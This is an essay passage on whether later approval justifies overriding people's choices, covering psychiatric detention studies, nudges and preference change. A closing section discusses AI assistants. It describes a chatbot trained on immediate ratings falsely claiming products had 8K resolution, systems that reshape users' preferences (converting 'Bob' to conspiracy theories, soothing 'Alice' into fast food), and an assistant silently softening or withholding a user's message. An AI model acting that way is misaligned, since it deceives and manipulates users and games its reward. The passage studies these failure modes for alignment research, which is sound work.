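If about 40% of patients detained over their objections later endorse the decision, whether that is a good result depends on what similar patients would say if doctors had let them go home. Gardner and colleagues interviewed only people whom the hospitals had admitted. Patients who refuse admission and go home are probably less ill, so the two groups can't be compared directly. Any who died after going home could not be interviewed, which would make sending patients home look better than it was.

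Experiments on defaults compare groups given different defaults. In the experiment on donating to hurricane relief, people were about equally satisfied with their choice whichever option the researchers had preselected. Either group's ratings alone would look like an endorsement of its default.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, proposes a version of this test for a single person, mainly with parents and children in mind. In this version, a child's later approval can justify a parent's decision if the child will reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. In the invented example, at most 25% of people could meet this condition, because only 25% of those left alone did not approve of being left alone. When a child would be glad either way, Howard thinks parents must decide on other grounds. If an adult who has refused would be glad either way, that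 seems to favour leaving her alone, since forcing her does some harm and her later approval gives no reason to do it.

### Justifying past choices

People may approve of an outcome because they feel responsible for it. In a type of experiment first run in 1956, people rate some objects, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls, as if people were persuading themselves that they had chosen well.

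Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that the ratings could change this way without any self-persuasion. They asked people to rate paintings twice and only then to choose, as Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) explain in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. Ratings of the paintings people later chose had already risen, so the choice could not have been the cause. A first rating is only a rough measure of taste. If it is too low for a painting somebody really likes, the second rating will probably be higher, and the person will probably choose that painting too.

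Blind choices avoid this problem because people cannot choose according to taste when they cannot see the options, according to the review *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment of this kind by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, who led people to believe they were choosing subliminally when their choices were arbitrary. People came to like an option if they thought they had chosen it, but not if they thought a computer had.

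Self-justification is therefore probably a smaller problem for open overrides, since a detained patient knows that somebody else made the decision. It may be a larger problem for defaults, because a worker who stays in a pension can easily feel that he chose it.

People also rationalize things they did not choose. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) studied opinion before and after a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of a presidency. In each case, people saw the new situation more favourably once it took effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* quotes Laurin as saying this happens "immediately". Some of the quick rise in New Zealand smokers' support for smoke-free bars may therefore have come before they had learned anything about what the bars were like.

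People seem more likely to make the best of a restriction when they have no hope of avoiding it. In the experiments in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, people who believed a restriction was certain viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, and placed less value on the freedom they would lose. When the researchers described the same restriction as uncertain, people did the opposite. If detained patients behave like this, those with no prospect of release should approve of their detention more readily than those who expect to win an appeal. There is little sign of this so far. German patients had more legal safeguards than English ones and approved more often, and Irish patients' satisfaction was not significantly linked to whether a tribunal had reviewed their case.

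### Endorsing a choice they never made

*Choice blindness* is people's failure to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. Johansson and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For three pairs per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected. Participants noticed only about a third of these swaps. For the rest, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

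The mistake also influenced later choices. When participants saw the same pairs again, without swaps, they picked their original face 93% of the time if there had been no swap the first time, but only 44% of the time after a swap they had not noticed. When they rated each face on its own at the end, they also gave higher ratings to the faces they had first rejected.

Participants kept to their first choice after 83% of the swaps they noticed. This suggests that knowing about the swap largely prevents the change, but people may also have noticed a swap more easily when they already had a strong preference. The 83% figure also covers some swaps that participants mentioned only at the end of the experiment, after they had chosen again.

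The effect occurs with food and drink as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them, and again people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half.

A patient whom police took to hospital in handcuffs is unlikely to think later that she asked to go, and researchers who record her refusal at admission don't have to rely on her memory. Choice blindness is a greater concern when people don't know they were steered, as with an unnoticed default or an AI system that gradually shifts what its users like.

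### A default's effect a day later

A default might also change what people want afterwards. Somebody who goes along with a preselected option may later infer that they liked it. Van Rookhuijzen, De Vet and Adriaanse (2021), in *The Effects of Nudges*, tested whether a default still affects people's choices a day after researchers remove it. They used a choice from Wachner and colleagues between a normal questionnaire and a longer one for the same pay. They preselected the longer version for some participants on the first day and for nobody on the second.

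| Chose the longer questionnaire | Longer version preselected on day 1 | Nothing preselected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, day 1 | 57.2% | 50.9% | 6.3 points |
| Experiment 1, day 2 | 51.4% | 45.6% | 5.8 points |
| Experiment 2, day 1 | 64.3% | 55.5% | 8.8 points |
| Experiment 2, day 2 | 62.5% | 53.2% | 9.3 points |

Almost all of the effect remained the next day. The first experiment is weak evidence by itself, because its second-day gap narrowly missed statistical significance and the researchers had recruited more people after seeing early results. But the gap was clearer in the second experiment, which had 1,036 people.

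It is less certain that the default changed anybody's attitude. In the second experiment, people who chose the longer questionnaire rated longer questionnaires 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who chose the normal one, but they may have felt that way beforehand. The nudged group as a whole was no more favourable than the other group, but a change could easily have been missed. As with the donation default, only about 9 in 100 people chose differently, so even a 1.2-point change in each of them would have raised the group's average by only about 0.1 points. People may also have repeated their choice to be consistent.

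In a third experiment, 969 people made hypothetical choices in an online supermarket that preselected and enlarged a healthier product. The nudge had no lasting effect on their choices the next day. Perhaps most people have settled tastes in food but have never thought about whether they like long questionnaires. The experiment with advance directives fits this explanation, since defaults had a lasting effect on people's answers about dialysis but no clear effect on whether they put comfort ahead of a longer life.

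### The clown's broken legs

Some philosophers think certain kinds of later approval should not count at all. Jon Elster, whose account Howard uses, describes *adaptive preferences*, which form when people's options shrink and they come, without realising it, to want something they can still have. Such a preference is hard to tell apart from putting up with a bad situation.

Howard illustrates this with an old clown from the Fratellini circus family, who recalled on French television that "my father, bless him, broke my legs" to make him walk comically. The clown evidently approved, but breaking a boy's legs closes off many other careers, and the father could not have known whether his son would really approve or just make the best of the options he had left. If the father had spared his legs, the son would presumably have been glad of that too, and his approval would not have raised the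 same doubt.

Approval from a patient on a locked ward raises a similar doubt, because she has few alternatives to accepting her situation. The doubt is smaller after discharge, especially if treatment has given her more options than she had when she was ill. In that case, her original refusal may have been the adaptive preference, if she had come to expect little from life after years of illness.

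### Being glad of a worse outcome

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that later approval can mislead even when it is reasonable. Someone who stays in to work on a paper because she will be glad of it tomorrow is reasoning well, since she will be glad precisely because working was the better choice. A 14-year-old who decides to conceive because she will love the child and be glad she had it is also predicting correctly, but she should still wait. Her love for a particular child will later make it reasonable to be glad that the child exists, but she has no such reason now because she does not love that child yet.

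Asking about both choices shows part of the problem, because if the girl waits, she will love a later child and be glad she waited. But Harman argues that being glad either way does not make both choices reasonable, since the girl's life would go much better if she waited. Measuring how glad people are can be even more misleading. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, yet she would be more intensely glad of that child than she would ever be about deciding against it, so a survey of willingness to pay would favour the worse choice.

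Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a good reason to make it. The exceptions are when the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading evidence, from love for somebody, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Few hospital admissions lead to such an attachment, but a woman who met her husband on the ward might be glad she was admitted whether or not she had needed to be. Researchers could identify cases like hers by asking patients why they approve.

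Howard objects that this list excludes too much, because parents often make decisions that shape who their children become. The two also disagree about parents who decline to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that provides some hearing. Harman thinks it is worse to be deaf, so the parents would be making a mistake even though they could later reasonably be glad of it. Howard doubts that it is worse. The child's later approval can't show who is right, because the child would probably be glad either way.

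Harman leaves open whether people can also reasonably regret what was best for them. If they can, one of the Danish women who still dream about being force-fed might reasonably wish it had never happened, even if it saved her life. Comparing approval rates would then undervalue the override.

### Experiences that change what people value

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes a person's values. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of somebody who prefers to remain childless until a government nudge leads them to adopt a child. They bond with the child and are glad of the nudge, so it passes Sunstein and Thaler's test of leaving people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew thinks this verdict is wrong, because the government steered the person towards a goal they did not have, knowing they would acquire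 it afterwards.

A natural remedy is to require approval both before and after the override, although Pettigrew argues that this still fails in some cases. The test concerns what people would say if they had time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no irrational biases, so an actual refusal doesn't automatically rule out an override. This hypothetical approval is close to a reflective preference, and a refusal during a manic episode may be a poor guide to it. A directive that the patient signed while well is better evidence.

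Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no single answer when people might be happy with either choice. They suggest that looking directly at people's welfare may help, although two very different lives may be hard to compare. Sunstein had already recommended this for nudges that create the preference they satisfy. For hospital admission, it would mean comparing how people who refuse admission fare in health, work and relationships when doctors admit them anyway and when they don't, as well as asking them what they think.

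Most overrides probably do not change people this much. A default pension changes few workers' values, and a patient who wanted to keep her job before a psychotic episode usually wants to keep it afterwards. Recovery from a long eating disorder is a more plausible example of such a change, since many patients say the illness changed their values.

People who have been through an experience can advise those who haven't, but their advice may have the same fault as their approval. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses the objection that parents are unreliable guides to parenthood because they think of how glad they are that their own children exist. Former patients seldom have such a strong reason to be glad they were ill or detained, so their advice may be more reliable in this respect.

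### Telling learning from adaptation

Some approvals deserve weight even though the override caused them. Sunstein describes a man who likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. He now can't imagine why anybody would do it. The warnings changed what he wants by making him take a real danger seriously.

John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment replaces a patient's philosophical belief with a different one. He thought it irrelevant that she might later endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Howard replies that whether her endorsement matters depends on how the treatment works. If the treatment simply implants her approval, that approval provides no justification. But everyone's values have causes, including upbringing and education, and a patient may have good reasons for her new view that do not depend on how she came to hold it.

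If a change of mind is learning, it should last after the person is told how it came about. But lasting after disclosure isn't enough to show learning, because in the advance directive experiment, most of the effect of two opposite defaults remained after participants were told about them. Hospital patients already know that doctors overrode them, but the main studies did not test whether they would still approve after hearing how people come to accept what has happened to them.

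Approval is also more convincing if it lasts after the pressure ends. Gardner and colleagues interviewed patients after discharge, so their study meets this condition, and their check on mood is some evidence that patients were not just coming to terms with the past. The English patients who gave their views after a year meet it if they were no longer detained. The Maudsley study mostly does not, because its patients gave their views in hospital or as they were leaving. Among the nudges, the questionnaire default meets the condition for a single day, and the food default does not meet it. British workers who had been through automatic enrolment were, if anything, less likely to sign up for their next pension. But adaptation can also last, as it did for the old clown.

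People who have experienced both conditions may be the best judges. Households that received the energy letters had also lived without them, and on average they put a positive value on another winter of letters. In the bipolar survey, most people who had been detained supported self-binding. Many of them had probably also had episodes in which nobody intervened, but the researchers did not report figures for that group separately. Supporting one's own plan is also different from approving of detention in general.

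The Indian students whose lecturers collected their phones had presumably attended lectures with phones before, so they too had experienced both conditions. The trial shows that the ban itself made them more supportive of restrictions, but either learning or adaptation could explain this. Researchers could return the phones for a term and then ask again. They could also ask the students who kept their phones throughout whether they were glad nobody had taken them.

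## From an average approval rate to a single decision

Suppose a doctor knows that 52% of patients who refused hospital later said they had needed it, and another patient is now refusing. Whether 52% is high enough depends on how much good an override would do if she came to welcome it, and how much harm if she didn't. Let *p* be the chance that she will later approve, *B* the benefit of a welcome override and *H* the harm of an unwelcome one. Overriding her does more good than harm on average if

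*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

| Harm compared with benefit | Approval needed | Does 52% pass? |
|---|---|---|
| *H* is one ninth of *B* | 10% | Easily |
| *H* equals *B* | 50% | Narrowly |
| *H* is twice *B* | 67% | No |

In the last row, overriding 100 such patients would produce 52 units of benefit and 96 of harm. The working estimate of 40% for patients whom doctors legally detain would pass only if *B* were more than one and a half times *H*. That may be true of someone who would otherwise die, but it is doubtful for someone who would otherwise have a bad week at home. Approval rates can't show which case applies to a patient, because they measure how many patients later approved, not how much was at stake for each.

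The 52% is also an uncertain estimate of *p*. It comes from only 64 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 64%. It also measures how many patients accepted the need, rather than how many approved of the force.

Even with perfect values, the formula uses a refusal only as evidence of what the patient will say later, whereas a person with decision-making capacity may have a right to refuse treatment that she would probably come to welcome. It also ignores that people who hear about an unwelcome detention may lose trust in doctors and avoid them when they need help. And it counts only the patient's good, so her family's relief and any danger to her neighbours have to be considered separately.

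### Average and marginal cases

Approval rates can differ greatly between groups of patients. Among Gardner and colleagues' refusers, 64% of those who thought they were ill changed their minds, compared with 35% of the rest. If *B* equals *H*, a doctor using the overall rate would override both groups, but would override only those who thought they were ill if using the separate rates. More detail about patients would improve the forecast further, but the groups soon become too small to give reliable rates, and the 35% is already based on only 23 people.

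Averages are especially misleading about *marginal cases*, in which competent judges could disagree about whether to override. Suppose a hospital detains 100 patients. Sixty are clear-cut cases, and 42 of them later approve. The other 40 are marginal, and 10 of them approve. Approval is 52% overall but only 25% in the marginal cases. If *B* equals *H*, the hospital should stop detaining marginal patients, even though its overall rate passes the test.

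Changes in policy mostly affect marginal cases. Knopf (2026), in *'The story is always the same'*, reports that leaders in North Carolina want to cut unnecessary commitments. Alin (2026), in *LA County Expands Psychiatric Hold Authority to Private Hospital ERs*, reports that five hospitals in California will train emergency doctors to place patients on psychiatric holds. This may change who gets detained, because different people will be deciding. The average approval rate among patients already in hospital is a poor guide to either change.

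### Judgement calls in Allegheny County

The best evidence on marginal admissions comes from the county around Pittsburgh. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied 16,630 evaluations in which an emergency doctor decided whether to hospitalise an adult under 65 involuntarily. Each was the person's first such evaluation. Doctors hospitalised 78% of these people, at first for up to five days.

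Simply comparing people who were hospitalised with people who were released would be misleading, because doctors try to hospitalise those in most danger. *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (Psychiatric News, 2026), which reports on how patients were doing after five years, has the same problem. Involuntary treatment might have lowered those patients' functioning, or they might have been more ill to begin with.

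Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem by using chance differences in which doctor a patient saw. The evaluation must happen within two hours of arrival, and whichever doctor is free takes the most urgent case, so the choice of doctor within a given hospital and shift is close to random. That choice greatly affects a patient's chance of being hospitalised, because doctors' hospitalisation rates range from 64% near the bottom to 93% near the top.

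Imagine that 1,000 people see doctors of the first kind and 1,000 see doctors of the second. The two groups should be alike on average, but the second has 290 more hospitalisations. If it also has 2.9 more deaths, the extra hospitalisations presumably caused them, and the effect of hospitalising one person is

extra deaths / extra hospitalisations = 2.9 / 290 = 1.0%.

The real calculation used all 424 doctors and adjusted for patients' characteristics, but the logic is the same. It covers only people whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw, and not those whom every doctor would have hospitalised or every doctor would have released. The researchers estimate that about 43% of evaluations were judgement calls of this kind. (This is more than the 29-point gap above because it includes the most extreme doctors.)

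| Judgement calls, within three months | If released | Effect of hospitalisation | If hospitalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | +1.0 points | 2.1% |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | +2.6 points | 5.9% |

Hospitalisation thus nearly doubled both dangers it was legally meant to prevent. This may be partly because it disrupted people's lives. Earnings fell by $1,128 in the following quarter, and people who had not recently used a homeless shelter became more likely to need one. Emanuel and colleagues found no sign that hospitalisation increased outpatient care or improved medication use, either of which might have offset this harm.

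The writer Freddie deBoer criticises the method in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He doubts that patients see doctors at random, and that doctors affect patients only by deciding whether to hospitalise them. The first doubt seems weaker, because patients' recorded characteristics helped predict who went into hospital but not which kind of doctor they saw. As for the second, separate staff treat patients once they reach the ward, so an emergency doctor has little influence over their care there.

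A harder problem is that doctors may differ in skill. If those who hospitalise fewer people are better at spotting who is in danger, some of the extra deaths may come from the other doctors' poor selection of patients rather than from hospitalisation. The researchers checked that doctors who were more likely to hospitalise one type of patient, such as men, were more likely to hospitalise others too. This makes the problem less likely, but it can't show whether doctors chose equally well among similar patients.

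Even if the estimate is right, it may not apply elsewhere. Where doctors hospitalise fewer people, the marginal patient is probably sicker and may gain more from treatment. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy say it would be wrong to conclude that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good, but they do conclude that the county overuses them in judgement calls.

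### Deaths and approval rates

The researchers did not ask whether anyone approved of being hospitalised, so their results can't show that judgement-call patients resented it. Approval could even be high while hospitalisation was causing deaths. If 1,000 such patients were sent to hospital, about 21 would die by suicide or overdose in the next three months, compared with about 11 if doctors had released them all. A survey would miss the ten who died because of the admission, but including their views would not change the approval rate by much more than one percentage point. The survivors couldn't tell whether hospital had raised their own risk.

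The study is evidence about the benefit (*B*) and harm (*H*) used to set the threshold, rather than the chance of approval (*p*). It suggests that doctors deciding marginal cases in this county overestimate the benefit or underestimate the harm. Either mistake would lead them to accept too low a chance of approval.

Approval may also be lower in marginal cases. English patients who had been functioning worse at admission were more likely to approve a year later, and patients whose admission is a judgement call are presumably functioning better than clear-cut cases. But nobody has measured their approval, and it would be a mistake to apply the 40% or 52% to them as if they were typical.

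### How well people predict for others

A doctor has to estimate *p* for the particular person being evaluated. In *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, an interview with Aftab, Welle, one of the Allegheny researchers, recalls asking a doctor how often he felt certain of his decision by the end of an evaluation. The doctor said "rarely". There is little direct evidence on how well doctors predict later approval, but economists have studied how people other than doctors decide when to override someone.

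In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) let 303 people in Cologne remove options from a future participant's menu. One menu offered €15 in six months, €3 today and €10 in six months, or €5 today and €1 in six months. People could also just advise against an option, so they didn't have to impose a restriction to express an opinion.

People who could restrict another person's menu of payments removed the least patient option about a third of the time and the most patient one only 5% of the time. In most cases where they restricted the menu, they said this made the other person better off. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself. They were not mainly protecting people from the temptation of immediate cash, because delaying every payment by a week did not make them restrict the menu less.

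The researchers then tested two ways people might use themselves as a guide. People who regret being impatient might remove options they wish they could resist, so impatient people would impose the most patience on others. Or people might impose their own ideals, so patient people would impose the most. The results clearly favoured the second explanation. Among those who ever restricted a menu, the most patient allowed others about €1 less today than the least patient did, out of a possible range of about €5.

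People also overestimated how much others shared their tastes. Patient people expected others to choose patiently, so they thought a strict limit would affect few people. Among those who imposed restrictions, 30% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Telling participants how others had chosen did not eliminate the bias. They did adjust somewhat for individuals, imposing less patience on someone who was happy to be impatient than on someone who regretted it.

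If doctors reason this way, a doctor who would want treatment for themselves will expect patients to be grateful for it and will set *p* too high. But doctors have training and experience that these participants lacked, and far more than €15 is at stake in their decisions.

### Informing and restricting

Better knowledge of what someone wants should reduce these errors, but it doesn't settle whether to use force. In *Free to Fail?* (2023), Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues told more than 14,000 Americans across two experiments about a person who was about to choose a gamble over a safe $4 because he was mistaken about the odds. The participants also learned that he would prefer the $4 if he knew the true odds. About 85% in the first experiment were willing to correct the mistake, but only about a third were willing to remove the gamble.

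Uncertainty about the person's wishes can't explain this reluctance, because participants knew what he would want if he were informed. Many evidently cared about leaving him the choice. But when the second experiment made participants pick an option for him, only about 70% picked the one he would have wanted, even though they all knew his informed preference.

The person's knowledge also matters. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, let participants either impose an option on somebody or leave that person to choose between a lottery and a safe €15. Participants intervened over 60% less often when the person had full information about the lottery. When participants could supply the missing information, about 80% did so.

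Participants who chose to intervene were 30 percentage points less likely to correct the person's mistake by informing them. However, only about 3% of participants seemed to withhold information strategically to justify intervening.

Grossmann also told some participants what the other person would choose if fully informed. Those who intervened used this information but seemed to give their own preference about as much weight. They also leaned towards safety. When both people preferred the safe €15, the participant imposed it 80% of the time, but when both preferred the lottery, the participant imposed it only 52% of the time. People may fear being responsible for a bad outcome, even from a gamble both people wanted. Doctors could have the same fear about sending a patient home.

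The threshold formula compares an override only with doing nothing, but learning why someone refuses can reveal another option. A patient who refuses admission because she thinks she will lose her flat may agree to come in once somebody arranges to pay the rent. Even when an override has a good chance of later approval, it is the wrong choice if a conversation would have worked as well.

### The missing verdicts

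Doctors get lopsided feedback on their forecasts, which makes it harder for experience to correct them. If a doctor releases a patient who then does something terrible, the case becomes widely known. In 2012 a mentally ill man whom doctors had previously hospitalised against his will opened fire at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, killing two people. Emanuel and colleagues believe the shooting influenced later judgement calls. When a doctor hospitalises someone unnecessarily, the mistake usually goes unnoticed, because no one can identify which patients would have been fine at home.

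Later approval has the same gap, because nobody observes what an overridden patient would have said if doctors had left her alone. This also affects the threshold, because patients who would have been glad either way should not count in favour of an override. If they are 20% of all patients, only 32% are better off by their own later judgement, while 48% disapprove. When *B* equals *H*, the override therefore fails the test even though 52% approve.

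A randomised trial would show how often people approve of each outcome, but deciding at random whom to detain would be unethical. The near-random assignment of doctors to patients could provide much of the same information. Researchers would ask everyone evaluated, whether hospitalised or released, if the doctor had made the right decision. The figures below are invented, apart from the hospitalisation rates.

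| For every 1,000 people evaluated | Doctors who hospitalise 64% | Doctors who hospitalise 93% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalised | 640 | 930 | 290 more |
| Hospitalised and approve | 384 | 471 | 87 more |
| Released | 360 | 70 | 290 fewer |
| Released and approve | 263 | 60 | 203 fewer |

In this example, the 290 extra hospitalisations produce 87 extra approvals, so 30% of the people in these judgement calls approve of being hospitalised. When doctors release the same 290 people, 203 of them (70%) approve. Releasing them is clearly more popular, but a survey of patients hospitalised by the stricter doctors would not show this, because it would find 51% approval (471 out of 930).

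Such a study would still have to account for people who died or refused to answer. It would also need to check whether some doctors win more approval by listening better, since that would affect patients' answers whatever the doctor decided. Its rates would describe a group, so a doctor would still have to judge which patients resembled that group. Welle told Aftab that he would like to run representative surveys of people who have been through psychiatric hospitalisation. To fill this gap, the surveys would also have to include people whom doctors sent home.

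## How AI systems estimate what users would endorse

A man who has quarreled with his brother might ask an AI assistant at midnight to write and send a message cutting off contact. The assistant predicts from similar conversations that he will regret it. It could send the message, suggest waiting until morning, or refuse. Refusing, or sending something milder without telling him, would override his immediate choice. The assistant has to estimate whether he would endorse that a week later, and the only information it has about him is his request and whatever it has stored.

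The usual way of training assistants does little to fill this gap. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate an assistant's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that this model scores highly. People usually give the ratings right after reading the answer, so a well-written message to the brother could get a high rating at midnight even if the user would later regret sending it.

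### Inferring preferences from imperfect choices

Some researchers try to infer people's preferences from their behavior. The simplest method assumes that people choose what is best for them, so if the man often sends angry messages, the system concludes that he wants to send them. Evans and colleagues (2015) added a model of human error. Their method takes a record of choices and some assumptions about how people go wrong, such as by giving too little weight to the future, and looks for the preferences that, combined with those errors, would best explain the choices. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as an example of correcting for cognitive biases.

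Different preferences can explain the same choice. Suppose sending the message gives the man 6 units of relief tonight and does him 10 units of harm later, but at midnight he counts future harm at only half its size. He sends it because the relief outweighs the 5 units of harm he counts, and he ends up 4 units worse off. Another man would get the same relief but suffer only 5 units of harm, which he counts in full. He also sends his message, and he ends up 1 unit better off. A system cannot tell the men apart if its only data are the two messages.

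Choices made in advance can help tell the two men apart. If the assistant asks about angry messages a week before any quarrel, the relief of sending one and the harm it causes both lie in the future, so the first man discounts them equally and asks the assistant to hold such messages back, while the second man does not ask for this. But the method still assumes that each man has a settled preference underneath his errors, an assumption Sugden doubted in the case of nudges. The system will produce an estimate even if a man has no settled view of his brother.

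### Asking users to reflect

An assistant could instead ask the man what he wants and help him think about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested such a system with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. In the first of two studies, 21 people watched a simple computer game in which characters pick apples in their own and one another's orchards, and judged whether one character behaved respectfully. Each person criticised a few examples. A language model then suggested which criteria the person seemed to be using and what others they might consider, and the person replied. The person then answered one more question, about an example the system could not classify with confidence. A language model used the whole conversation to predict the person's verdicts on new examples.

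The reflective system's predictions scored 68%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A version without the reflective conversation scored 59%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and the scores were 65% with the conversation and 53% without it. But a conventional model trained on 30 of each person's answers reached 79% on these dilemmas. The reflective system used only six examples per person, so it may be most useful when people have time for just a few questions.

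The system ran on GPT-3.5. A current model would probably predict better, but it could still influence the views it is meant to predict. Several participants changed their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may be one, but the system had chosen what participants thought about. Participants also gave the verdicts used to test the system straight after the conversation, so the results show that it can predict their immediate views but not what they will endorse a month later. Someone who is still furious may also be unable to reflect calmly, however good the system's questions are.

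### Rating advice after the outcome

Another approach is to collect the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. In one example, a customer needed an 8K television, but none of the three on offer had that resolution. A chatbot trained on ratings from the end of the conversation claimed that two of them did.

Waiting to see how advice turns out for real customers would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. After the chatbot has answered, another language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, learns whether the product meets the customer's needs, and only then rates the chatbot. A rating at the end of the conversation would depend on what the customer expects to happen, so the chatbot could raise it by creating false hopes, which no longer help once the customer has seen the outcome. Liang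 and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulated outcomes are somewhat inaccurate, because the chatbot's claims do not affect them. Inaccurate outcomes could still train the chatbot to give poor advice.

One study tested two chatbots on 200 people, who made imaginary purchases and rated the service from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Regretted the decision |
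|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked at nothing else would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

The test was one-sided because people who decided not to buy learned nothing further, so their second rating would not have shown whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The customer's needs were also fixed, and it was easy to check whether a product met them. For the message to the brother, a simulation would have to predict both the brother's reply and what the man will care about a month later. Even real hindsight can mislead in a single case, since people tend to judge a restriction by how things turned out.

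### Ranking posts by considered ratings

Social media feeds and video sites often rank items by how likely the user is to click on them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but later makes users trust the feed less. A system that maximises only the next click will always choose clickbait. Over a longer period, the loss of trust reduces clicks, and they note that YouTube explored optimising over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

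A platform can also ask some users, a day after they see an item, whether it was worth their time, then train a model to predict the answers and rank items by those predictions. Suppose 1,000 people see two posts. The first, about a celebrity quarrel, gets 200 clicks, and 40 of those readers later say it was worth reading. The second, about how to repair a bicycle, gets 100 clicks, and 80 of those readers say so. Ranking by the later answers instead of by clicks would move the bicycle post above the quarrel.

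These ratings also have weaknesses. Non-response can skew them, as it can in hospital surveys. Some people praise the bicycle post because they would like to be the sort of person who repairs bicycles. And after a year of use, the feed has helped to form its users' tastes, so a high rating may show only that they have learned to like what it gives them.

### When the system can change what people want

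Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem in which a system's actions can change a person's preferences. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate this now and scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every showing at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and that the system shows him conspiracy theories three times.

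| Preferences used to judge the three showings | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's at the time of each showing | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

A system that maximises either of the last two totals will convert him. The incentive is strongest when the total counts only his final preferences, because his original objection is then ignored.

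Something similar could happen with ordinary requests. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order some. Her first instruction works like a self-binding directive. But if the assistant has learned to maximise her eventual satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her health worries until she enjoys fast food without guilt. She would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

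Judging everything by people's initial preferences would protect Alice and Bob but could trap other people in theirs. If Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist and then lost interest, the system would try to convert him back. A therapy chatbot that was guided only by what a patient wanted on the first day might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

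Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and found faults in all of them. The most cautious lets a system act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it can also rule out useful help, because a single possible set of preferences that rates the result lower is enough to stop the system from acting. The meaning of "doing nothing" is also unclear when somebody has made a request. Carroll and colleagues take it to mean that the system doesn't exist, in which case the man would type the message himself. If it means leaving the message unsent, then doing nothing already overrides him.

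Their analysis also suggests why ratings at the end of a conversation are a poor guide to what users would endorse. Users rate the conversation after the assistant has had a chance to influence them, but before they have lived with the consequences.

### Endorsement as a formal condition

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model and make later endorsement an explicit requirement. They describe everything that happens between a system and a user up to time *T* as a trajectory, τ. It includes the system's actions, how it presents options, and how the user's beliefs and preferences change along the way. An acceptable system must satisfy

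dissatisfaction with τ, judged by the user's preferences at time *T* ≤ ε,

where ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers allow. Dissatisfaction is high if the user, looking back, would have preferred some other course that was readily available.

A system can meet this condition by serving the user well or by changing the preferences the user has when looking back. In the invented figures below, the limit is 3.

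| What the assistant does | Dissatisfaction by the man's original values | Dissatisfaction by his values a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Persuades him to wait until morning | 2 | 2 |
| Sends the message | 8 | 8 |
| Sends it, then keeps telling him that his brother is toxic | 9 | 1 |

The last course is the worst by the values he started with, yet it passes, and with the best score.

Kanwal and Tran include safeguards against this. Their scheme aims for the system's best estimate of the user's well-being, with endorsement as one of several conditions. Another condition limits the system's influence on the user's preferences. It compares the preferences the user is expected to have under the system with those expected under a baseline, and caps both the total difference over time and the size of each step.

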